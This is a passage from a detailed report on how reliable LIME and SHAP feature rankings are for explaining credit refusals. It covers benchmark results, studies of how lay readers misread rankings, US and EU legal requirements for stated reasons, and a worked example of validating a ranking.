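| 85–90% | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 95–100% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

More accurate models did not reliably get more faithful explanations. KernelSHAP's scores tended to fall as accuracy rose, while LIME's showed no clear pattern. Pereira and colleagues think the complexity of the dataset, including its number of features, matters more. Rahnama and colleagues also found no general rule. On real data, explanations improved with model accuracy for naive Bayes but worsened for logistic regression.

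Feature ablation's high scores don't show that it is the best method, because the test works in much the same way, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. Both replace features and measure how the output changes. On a second measure, which removes features in order of rank, the three methods were nearly equal. For models with F1 scores of 70–75%, all three averaged between 0.49 and 0.50.

The settings also limit what the benchmark shows about LIME. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation and a kernel width of 0.1, both far below the defaults in LIME's software. Their datasets had 93 features on average, and one had 1,776, far more than the 200 samples. They also gave KernelSHAP only 200 samples, which may explain some of its decline if the more accurate models came from datasets with more features.

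LIME's explanations changed less than KernelSHAP's when the case changed slightly, but they were usually less faithful. In eight of the ten accuracy bands, LIME's explanations were less faithful for cases the models got wrong than for cases they got right. A lender that tested LIME only on correct decisions would therefore probably overestimate how well it explains mistaken ones.

### What a passed test supports

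A method's success on a transparent model is weak evidence that it will work on a complex one. Rahnama and colleagues treat their test as a minimum requirement, because a method that can't explain a simple model shouldn't be trusted on a harder one. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested LIME, SHAP and other methods on thousands of artificial tasks and several real ones, and all of them eventually failed to attribute the output correctly.

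A good average is also weak evidence about one person. If a method ranks features perfectly for 90% of applicants and in exactly the reverse order (a correlation of −1) for the other 10%, its average rank correlation is still 0.8. The 10% might all be self-employed people, to whom the model applies a different rule. On real census data, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME's accuracy for individual people ranged from the highest possible value to the lowest.

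A test on the applicant's own file can support a claim about her if the claim is specific. With 20 features, a lender could compute comprehensiveness for all 1,140 possible lists of three. It could then say that replacing her late payments, debt and credit history with a typical approved applicant's values lowers her predicted risk by 28 points, more than replacing any other set of three. That statement includes the baseline and the size of the change, and someone with access to the model could check it. It doesn't show how the three features rank against each other, or what would happen if she changed only one.

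## What do people conclude from a ranking?

Most lay people can see from a ranking which features counted most. Many then draw conclusions it can't support, such as what an applicant should change before applying again. They can make this mistake even when the ranking is faithful to the model. Rankings have helped people spot bad models, but mainly when the top features were obviously absurd.

### Spotting a bad model

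The original LIME studies give the best evidence that explanations help. In one, students judged a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, first from ten predictions alone and then after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The second time, far fewer students trusted the classifier, and nearly all suspected that it relied on snow.

Every student had taken a machine-learning course. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking a second time. The classifier was also deliberately bad, so lower trust was the right response. The study can't show whether LIME would also have lowered people's trust in a good classifier.

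The people who compared two text classifiers had no such training. Ribeiro and colleagues assumed only that they had a basic knowledge of religion. Most also chose the better classifier when the explanations came from a simpler method than LIME. In the follow-up, people deleted words they thought the classifier shouldn't use. At least half of them agreed on 174 of the roughly 200 words deleted, probably because irrelevant words such as "Posting" are easy to spot.

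A rejected loan applicant can't use common sense to check whether a ranking is accurate. Late payments and debt are sensible reasons to refuse a loan, so a ranking that names them looks right whether or not the lender's model used them.

### Trust without understanding

Professionals can query the model and check its explanations, but they often don't. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), found that data scientists often misused explanation tools and trusted the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that people tend to take charts like SHAP's at face value, and that errors can spread when experts pass them on to lay people.

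Someone can also exploit this trust. In a study with domain experts, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that misleading explanations could make people trust a problematic model. Their explanations had high fidelity to the model's outputs but were not faithful to how the model produced them. Suppose a lender's model penalises certain neighbourhoods, and people there tend to have more debt. A surrogate that uses only debt may match the model's outputs closely, and an expert who sees only the surrogate will find nothing wrong.

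Explanations don't reliably improve decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone. In another study, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI.

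*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which explanations increased trust whether they were good or bad. Other studies in the review found that after reading about a system, people overestimate how well they understand it. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods for text classifiers. Users were more satisfied with explanations of the whole model but found explanations of single predictions more practical.

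### What lay readers get right and wrong

The most direct evidence on lay readers comes from Xuan and colleagues' study of decisions about credit-card limits. They interviewed nine people, then ran an online experiment with 316. In the experiment, 158 people saw SHAP charts and the others saw curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. Most participants knew little about AI.

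Each person practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones. A SHAP chart contains the answers to four of the ten, such as which two features had the biggest impact. It doesn't contain the answers to the other six, which were about what would happen if a feature increased, what the applicant could change to reach a given score, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. For those six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", an option offered with every question.

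| What people had during practice | People | Correct, answerable questions | Correct, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and a short note on what it shows | 54 | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chart and a chatbot that explained its limits | 53 | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chart and a chatbot that also gave other explanations | 51 | 80.4% | 65.7% |

With only the chart and note, people gave an unsupported answer to about seven in ten of the unanswerable questions. People who had talked to one of the chatbots did better, even though they could not use it during the test. They also did better on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong, so they had probably not just learned to choose that answer more often. However, they spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may account for part of the gain.

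More information didn't help much unless it corrected the original mistake. In the interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed people three kinds of explanation side by side, which together could answer every question, but people often kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One participant wrongly inferred a feature's importance from the shape of a curve. When the SHAP chart matched that conclusion, the participant took the match as proof that this was a sound way to read curves. A lender that sends an applicant two rankings may only make her more confident in a misreading.

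There is little evidence from people who received explanations of real decisions about themselves. The applicants in this experiment were examples, so none of the participants had just been refused credit. The experiment used SHAP charts for a model with six features, so the results may not apply to a LIME list of three features chosen from twenty.

The people in other loan studies were further from the applicant's position. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed other people's applications. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judging on customers' behalf called one rule-based explanation "too difficult for a random bank consumer".

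An applicant may also not know what a listed feature means. In a questionnaire for *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) gives people the sentence "The customer did not get a loan because their Credit Score was 56.95" and asks whether they know what the score measures and whether they can tell if that value is high or low. Someone who can't tell can't use the reason, even if it is correct.

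### Taking the top feature as the thing to change

People often want to know what to do next. In the online experiment, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from their chart. Among people with SHAP charts, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could change. In the interviews, three of the nine participants tried to work this out from the directions of the SHAP scores. One reasoned that because three features had counted against the applicant, their values must be too low and should go up. But a feature can also count against someone because its value is too high, as is usually the case with debt.

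Even a reader who gets the direction right can pick the wrong feature. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 35%. Its model starts everyone at 10%. Late payments add 20 points and high debt adds 18, but if an applicant has both, only the larger number counts. Asking for a large loan adds 8 points. An applicant with all three has a predicted risk of 38%.

With an applicant who has none of these problems as the baseline, her SHAP scores are 11 for late payments, 9 for debt and 8 for loan size. LIME with a wide kernel gives the same scores if each problem affects half of past applicants.

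| Change | SHAP score | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 11 | 36% | Refused |
| Low debt | 9 | 38% | Refused |
| Smaller loan | 8 | 30% | Approved |

The applicant could spend years building a clean payment record and still be refused, when asking for a smaller loan would have been enough. The scores correctly split the 28-point gap between her risk and the baseline among the features. Late payments and debt rank high because either would add a lot of risk on its own, but removing one leaves the other in place.

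A counterfactual would show her that a smaller loan would have been approved, but people misread counterfactuals too. Seven of the nine interviewees assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original decision, so she might conclude that the lender refused her mainly because of the loan's size. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, counterfactuals also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the loan information and the AI's output, though those ratings don't measure actual understanding.

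Another option is to tell her what wouldn't help, such as "Even with no late payments, you would still be refused, because your debt is high." In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) asked 15 people which of two versions of feedback would be more useful to loan customers. One version described only a change that would leave the decision the same, while the other also gave a second feature as the reason. For refused loans, people chose the version with the reason 80% of the time.

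This shows what people prefer, not what they understand. The method also picks the second feature by how much its SHAP contribution grows as the first feature changes. It doesn't check whether changing the second feature would reverse the decision, so a lender would have to test that separately.

### Taking the list as a cause or as the whole reason

Some changes would improve an applicant's prediction without improving her finances. Suppose a model predicts a higher risk of default for people with many credit accounts, because past applicants in financial trouble often opened several. Closing two accounts would lower her predicted risk but wouldn't make her better able to repay. If she reads "many credit accounts" as a cause of default, she may wrongly think that closing them has made her less likely to default.

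Researchers often make this mistake when they treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. We know much less about how often applicants make it, because the studies of lay readers above didn't test for it.

Readers can also mistake a short list of reasons for a complete one. If the lender in the example sent only its top two reasons, it would leave out the loan's size, the only feature that would have got her approved if changed on its own. In the credit data that Pratama and Tseng used, it took six of the 17 features to account for 80% of the typical applicant's total attribution, so a letter with three or four reasons would usually leave out a substantial part of the attribution.

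People may not notice what an explanation leaves out until someone tells them. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people given a chatbot that explained only the SHAP chart's limits rated the chart as less detailed than people with no chatbot did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Some developers now pass the scores to a language model and ask it to explain them in prose. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, the study of energy systems mentioned earlier, does this with LIME and SHAP results so that people without technical training can follow them. Its fidelity and stability measures apply to the scores, so they can't detect mistakes the language model makes when it turns the scores into text.

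Pratama and Tseng checked the text itself. For each applicant, their system gave a language model the four strongest combined scores, with plus or minus signs to show whether each feature raised or lowered the risk. These four features held 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution on average, so the prompt left out the scores that made up more than a quarter of it. The prompt also included the applicant's details and the features that mattered most across all applicants.

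They audited the text for one applicant, who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predicted risk of default was 94%.

| Feature | Effect according to the scores | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
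| Age | Lowers risk | Raises risk |

The text read well, but it reversed three of the four effects that Pratama and Tseng could check. It also left out the loan amount, whose score was nearly three times the next largest, and cited age, which wasn't among the four drivers. Pratama and Tseng think the language model fell back on common beliefs about credit, such as that lending to new ventures is risky, when the scores contradicted them.

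One case can't show how often this happens, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters. Today's leading models have far more and may copy the signs more reliably. But the prompt contained the correct signs, so careful instructions aren't enough to prevent these errors. Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks: every feature named must be among the drivers supplied, every direction must match its score, and the text must mention the strongest driver. If the text fails, the lender would use a fixed template. The checks would have caught all of these errors, but they can't catch an error in the scores.

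Adding text to an explanation can increase trust whether or not the text is accurate. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust higher when explanation charts came with text from a language model. A one-point increase in someone's rating of their own understanding was associated with an increase of about 0.68 points in trust. Both are self-ratings, so people may have trusted the system more because they felt they understood it, even if they didn't.

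Lukassen and colleagues tested whether such text improves performance, using 60 forecasts of a household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and stood in for human readers, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

In the first task, the models had to judge how large each forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP scores and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when also given the text, which is not a reliable difference. In a second experiment, text raised their average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. Text written about a different week raised it to 3.90, but that increase just missed statistical significance.

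The text had its largest effect when Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. When given the text, the models recognised only 15% of these forecasts as unreliable, compared with 30% without it. They also became slightly more likely to accept the reliable forecasts, so the text seems to have made them more likely to accept any forecast. If people respond the same way, a well-written letter could make an applicant less likely to question a mistaken decision.

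### Does showing uncertainty help?

None of the user studies above shows that people understand a ranking better when they are told how uncertain it is. Bove and colleagues cite several proposals for measuring how much an explanation varies and showing users this variation as a form of uncertainty, but they report no experiment in which doing so improved understanding. Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a warning about unusual inputs before the text, where readers are less likely to overlook it than in the middle of fluent prose, but they haven't tested this.

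The closest evidence is the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, in which explaining a chart's limits raised the share of correct responses to questions the chart could not answer from 28.7% to 49.7%. But those limits apply to every SHAP chart and do not show how certain one applicant's scores are.

Showing a range around each score could even make a misreading worse, because more samples narrow the range but leave any bias in place. The applicant in the earlier decision-tree example might therefore treat a narrow range around LIME's misleading score for debt as strong evidence that paying off her debt would help.

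## What does the law ask of the reasons given, and can a ranking supply them?

A US lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific, principal reasons, which must be factors its model used. In the European Union, someone refused by an automated system can ask how the system used her data. None of the legal texts names LIME or SHAP or sets a numerical standard of faithfulness. A lender may take its reasons from a ranking if they are accurate. But US law leaves the lender some freedom over whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the first reason on the list.

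### What a US letter has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required these letters, known as adverse action notices, since Congress amended it in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her, and must either give its reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

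The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for Regulation B, also publishes an official interpretation of it. *Comment for 1002.9* requires that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If a model passes an applicant and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, so a ranking of the model's features would be the wrong source.

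Default LIME meets one of these requirements fairly well because, apart from sampling noise, it gives no score to a feature the model doesn't use. But it can rank a feature highly because of how the model treats other people, as it did with debt in the earlier decision-tree example. The letter would then name a factor that the model scores but that made no difference to this applicant. The interpretation doesn't define how much a factor must matter to be a principal reason.

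The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This spares the lender from publishing scores, but the applicant has to guess whether a longer or shorter residence would have helped.

Regulation B doesn't require the reasons in any order, so a lender needs only the right top-k set. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require an order when a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit score based on her credit report. The lender must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually up to four, "in the order of their importance". Employers, landlords and insurers have similar duties when they rely on such scores. This standard is harder for a noisy ranking to meet, since a test can often confirm which features belong in the top few without confirming their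 order. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the lender's separate duty to give the reasons for refusing the loan.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB once took the position that a lender can't excuse inaccurate reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand, and may not use a model that makes accurate reasons impossible. An endnote covered methods like LIME and SHAP without naming them. In it, the CFPB described after-the-fact explanations as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

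The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders, who often tick reasons on a sample form, that ticking the nearest available reason isn't enough if it is inaccurate. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If it cuts her credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Lenders often have to translate a model's feature names into phrases that customers recognise, and this can make the stated reasons inaccurate even when the ranking is faithful to the model.

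A Federal Register notice from the CFPB (2025) withdrew many guidance documents as of May 12, 2025, including both circulars, which are listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal has limited legal effect because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no duties of their own. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it did not affect the Act's requirements or the official interpretation. State attorneys general and other regulators can also enforce the Act.

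There is no longer an official statement that lenders must validate explanations like LIME's, but they still need to, because the law requires the reasons they give to be accurate. If a lender can't check its explainer, it can't know whether its letters name the factors that the model scored.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, and the new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes: the rule removes the "effects test", under which a policy could be discriminatory because of its results; narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying; and restricts special credit programmes. Lenders must still give reasons, and they still may not treat people differently because of characteristics such as sex. But Regulation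 B no longer offers a way to challenge a model solely because it disadvantages women through features that stand in for sex.

### Two acceptable comparisons, two orders

The official interpretation doesn't require any one method of choosing reasons from a credit score, but it gives two examples. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either example.

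The two examples can give different rankings even for a scorecard simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender requires 70 points and an applicant has 45.

| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 18 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Debt | 15 | 28 | 13 | 25 | 10 |
| Credit history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 27 | 7 |

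Many people who just pass also have late payments but pass because their debt is low. The applicant's main problem is debt if the comparison is with them, and late payments if it is with everyone. Both answers are accurate and acceptable under the interpretation.

SHAP fits the second example exactly. For a scorecard that adds up points, a factor's SHAP attribution is her points minus the average, so the sizes are 20 for late payments, 10 for debt and 7 for credit history. LIME compares her group with everyone outside it, which inflates her shortfall on any factor where many people share her group. Suppose she shares her late-payment category with 10% of applicants, her debt category with 25% and her credit-history category with 70%. LIME's scores then have sizes of 22.2 for late payments, 13.3 for debt and 23.3 for credit history.

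A letter with two reasons would therefore name late payments and debt under either of the CFPB's examples, but credit history and late payments under LIME. The interpretation doesn't settle whether these results are "substantially similar". That claim would be hard to defend in this case, because credit history, which LIME ranks first, comes last under both examples.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

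Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for writing these notices, which Shanklin and colleagues later examined. The bank filed a patent application for the procedure after it was proposed. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a customer would recognise, so that several measures of credit history become one reason. It then chooses a reference profile that the model would approve and uses a version of SHAP called Baseline Shapley to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score.

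Baseline Shapley, like ordinary SHAP, averages over every ordering of the features, but it starts from the reference profile instead of the average prediction. The letter lists the factors with the largest attributions.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this is the same as choosing the notice with the highest value of

$$\operatorname{Corr}\bigl(\Delta_G,\ |G\cap N|\bigr)$$

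Here *N* is the set of factors the notice names, and *G* is a group of factors that a tester replaces with the reference's values. Δ<sub>G</sub> is how far the model's score, which is higher for riskier applicants, falls as a result. The correlation is taken over many such groups, weighted as in KernelSHAP. A notice does well if the score falls further when the group contains more of its named factors. The bank's procedure therefore contains its own test of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the law justifies the procedure's choice of reference and the way it divides effects that factors produce together.

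Comparing a refused applicant with people close to the approval threshold has good support. A notice explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and is supposed to show where she fell short. The first of the CFPB's two examples also uses applicants who just passed. The bank's procedure allows this comparison, but the illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each feature. An applicant compared with that profile may learn how she differs from a very good customer, when she only needed to be an acceptable one. The case for comparing her with people near the threshold isn't conclusive, because the CFPB's second example uses all applicants and is just as lawful.

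The law offers much less guidance on joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 into 2 for credit history and 2 for credit use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

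Suppose the applicant needs to lower her log odds by 3.5 to get the loan. Correcting her credit use alone would be enough, because it would remove the whole joint effect of 4, but correcting either problem listed in the letter would not. If her credit use was high only because of a reporting error, the letter would give her no reason to check it. LIME would choose the same two reasons if it explained the log odds and each problem affected at most half of past applicants.

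Ranking factors by how much the score falls when each one alone changes doesn't work in general. When two problems share a single penalty, like late payments and debt in the earlier examples, this method assigns no effect to either. The duty to disclose the principal reasons doesn't settle how to treat either kind of joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the bank's procedure must both justify splitting the effect and explain how the resulting letter helps people find errors and improve their applications.

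### When the comparison group changes the first reason

The choice of reference group affects many applicants even when a lender accepts that the group should consist of people who just passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and trained boosted-tree models to predict default. They refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, then used Baseline Shapley to explain 400 refusals in each of five simulations. They compared each of these applicants with 50 people whose predicted risk was just low enough to pass.

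They chose those 50 people in two ways. The first was to sample at random from everyone who had just passed. The second was to pick the people most similar to the applicant under the model, meaning those who most often ended up in the same final group as the applicant in its decision trees. Switching from the first method to the second changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, even though the model and the applicants' records stayed the same.

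The model's errors mattered far less. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could derive reasons from both the model and the true formula for default risk. With the same comparison group, the leading reason matched for 93.2% of applicants.

One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of the limit on her credit cards and similar accounts. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the gap in log odds between her and each group.

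| Factor | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of cards and similar credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used 53% of its available credit on average, the same as she did, but only 54% of its members had any late payments. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, and they used only 27% of their credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the change was unusually large, so she isn't typical of the 32%.

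Comparing her with the similar group shows her how people with late payments still got approved. This may be more practical, since she can pay down a card sooner than she can clear her payment record, and a letter based on it would name both her late payments and her card use. Comparing her with the random group better reflects how serious the late payments were, but a letter based on that comparison would not mention her card use.

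The second-ranked reason in the random group shows how leaving out the direction can mislead. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her credit history counted against her. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a young credit history lowered the risk for people who used a lot of credit. A letter giving "length of credit history" as a reason would be accurate, but she would almost certainly take it to mean that her history was too short.

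The procedure treats credit limit, balance and the share of credit used as one factor, because changing one without the others would create an impossible applicant. The lender has to give a specific reason, but the attribution for the group doesn't show which of the three the letter should name.

These results come from simulated records and Baseline Shapley, so the 32% is not an estimate for real lenders or for LIME. But LIME also depends on a comparison group, made up of its perturbed samples, and few of those samples resemble people who narrowly passed.

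### What EU law adds

In the EU, the main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions, such as refusals of credit, that seriously affect someone and that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In its 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

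In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

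The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. LIME and SHAP scores don't provide this. In the earlier example of an applicant with late payments, high debt and a large loan, late payments ranked first, but only a smaller loan would have changed the decision. A lender can find this out by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. The Court offered this as one possible form of explanation, so rankings aren't unlawful just because they don't provide it. But a ranking alone would show her which data mattered, not how they led to the result.

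The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This could allow an authority to examine a model even if the applicant never sees it. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access where a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a loan officer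 makes the final decision using the system's output. The text doesn't define "main elements" or require a ranked list.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment that year postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the group that includes credit scoring, the new date is December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement doesn't clearly change its date. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and a lender could argue that nobody can use that right until the rules on high-risk systems apply. For an applicant refused now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

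### The cases for and against attribution methods

Lenders who use attribution methods can point out that US law doesn't prescribe a method, and that SHAP reproduces one of the CFPB's examples when the model is a simple scorecard. For a more complex model, Baseline Shapley accounts for the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference score without counting a joint effect twice. It also applies one rule to everyone, which is easier to audit than reasons that staff choose case by case.

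Critics object to how much choice these methods leave lenders. Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues, among others, on how ambiguous explanations let a company choose one that is hard to contest. Congress wanted notices partly because it expected lenders who must explain their decisions to discriminate less. But a lender that can choose among several defensible comparison groups after seeing the results could pick one that keeps an embarrassing factor out of the notice.

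LIME is harder to defend than Baseline Shapley on the first of the lenders' points, because its default scores can differ from both of the CFPB's examples even on a scorecard. Using a transparent model would remove the need for a surrogate, along with its errors, but the critics' objection to the choice of comparison group would remain. The scorecard above is fully transparent, yet either debt or late payments can lawfully be ranked first, depending on the group chosen.

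## When is a ranking reliable enough to show to the person affected?

A lender can show any part of a ranking that it can state as an exact claim and has tried but failed to disprove. Often only part of the ranking meets this standard. For example, the lender might be able to name two main reasons for a decision but not rank them or name any lesser ones.

The order of the checks matters, because averaging out the noise in a ranking is pointless if the surrogate was fitted to people who couldn't exist. Burger recommends deciding first which inputs the explanation should cover, then testing fit, plausibility and sensitivity, and reporting each result separately. In a single combined score, perfect repeatability could make up for a surrogate that gets the applicant's own prediction wrong.

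### Stating the claim

In an invented example, a lender's boosted-tree model gives an applicant a 42% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. The model uses five features: late payments, card use, loan size, length of credit history and income.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a bare list of features can be read as several different claims, so the lender first writes the sentence that the ranking has to support: "Compared with applicants we only just approved, these features did most to raise your predicted risk." It then picks 50 people whose predicted risk was just under the cutoff. Their average was 28%, which is 14 percentage points below the applicant's risk, and this is the gap to explain.

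A sentence fails this check if no result could show it to be false. "These were the most important factors" fails because it names neither a comparison group nor an effect. The lender should rewrite such a sentence before running anything. It should also choose the kind of comparison group in advance and use it for every applicant.

### Checking the samples and the fit

The lender first runs LIME with its default settings. Its data have columns for card balance, card limit and share of limit used. LIME draws each column separately, so in almost every sample the share used contradicts the balance and limit. The surrogate also puts the applicant's risk at 33%, nine points below the model's figure. That gap is larger than any feature's score in the explanation, since none is above seven points.

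To repair the samples, the lender treats the three card columns as one feature, as Sudjianto and Burakov do. It then builds each new sample from the applicant and one of the 50 people who just passed, tossing a coin for each feature to decide whose value to use. A feature's score is now roughly how many points her value adds compared with theirs.

Even when linked columns are swapped together, the whole record can still be implausible, so the lender runs an anomaly detector on the samples. The detector is set to flag 10% of real applicants, and it flags 13% of the samples. If it had flagged 40%, the lender could have swapped more of the correlated features together, but it could then no longer have ranked those features against each other.

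The lender then tests the surrogate on fresh samples. The typical error is 3 percentage points across all samples and 2 points where only one feature has changed. For the applicant's own record, the surrogate gives 41.4%, an error of 0.6 points. If the surrogate had fitted well overall but badly near her record, the lender could have given more weight to samples with only one or two changes, or allowed pairs of features to have joint effects. If neither worked, the lender should have stopped using the surrogate for her.

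### Checking the set, then the order

The lender runs the repaired version 20 times with 1,000 samples each. The table also includes results from the later checks.

| Feature | Mean score, points | Standard deviation between runs | KernelSHAP score | Retrained models with it in the top two | Average risk if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +6.5 | 0.2 | +6.5 | 25 of 25 | 35.0% |
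| Card use | +6.4 | 0.2 | +6.3 | 23 of 25 | 34.2% |
| Loan size | +1.5 | 0.2 | +1.4 | 2 of 25 | 39.6% |
| Credit history | +1.4 | 0.2 | +1.4 | 0 of 25 | 40.6% |
| Income | −1.6 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 of 25 | 43.6% |

| Check on the whole explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Error for her own record | 0.6 points |
| Typical error with one feature changed | 2 points |
| Typical error over all fresh samples | 3 points |
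| Runs with late payments and card use as the top two | 20 of 20 |
| Runs with late payments first | 13 of 20 |
| Retrained models with late payments first | 14 of 25 |

The top-two set is secure. Card use leads loan size by 4.9 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation of either score. The order within the set is not secure, because late payments lead card use by only 0.1. Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for the number of samples that two such scores would need at a 5% error rate:

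$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\text{gap}}\right)^2\left(s_1^2+s_2^2\right)$$

*s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much each score would vary if it came from a single sample. A standard deviation of 0.2 with 1,000 samples makes both about 6.3, so the formula gives about 31,000 samples, more than the 20,000 the lender has. The formula is only a rough guide for LIME, since it assumes that each feature has its own samples.

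The lender could collect the rest, but it stops here because it makes no claim about order in its letter. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedures can likewise end with "failed to verify". If the set had failed, the lender could have drawn more samples or moved the cutoff to a wider gap between features' scores. A list of three would be a poor choice here, because loan size and credit history are practically tied for third.

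### Comparing a second method and retrained models

The lender's first KernelSHAP run seems to contradict LIME. It gives late payments 15 points and card use 6. When methods conflict like this, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey, recommends checking first that both explain the same output with the same features, then that they use the same comparison group and treat missing features alike. The next step is to measure each method's sampling error against a longer run. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all these checks.

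Here the comparison groups differ, because the first KernelSHAP run compared the applicant with everyone. Against the 50 people who just passed, KernelSHAP gives 6.5 and 6.3, almost the same as LIME. If the methods had still disagreed about the set, the lender would have had to query the model to settle the matter. It should not simply prefer the better-known method, because Katakam warns that choosing by reputation can produce explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate.

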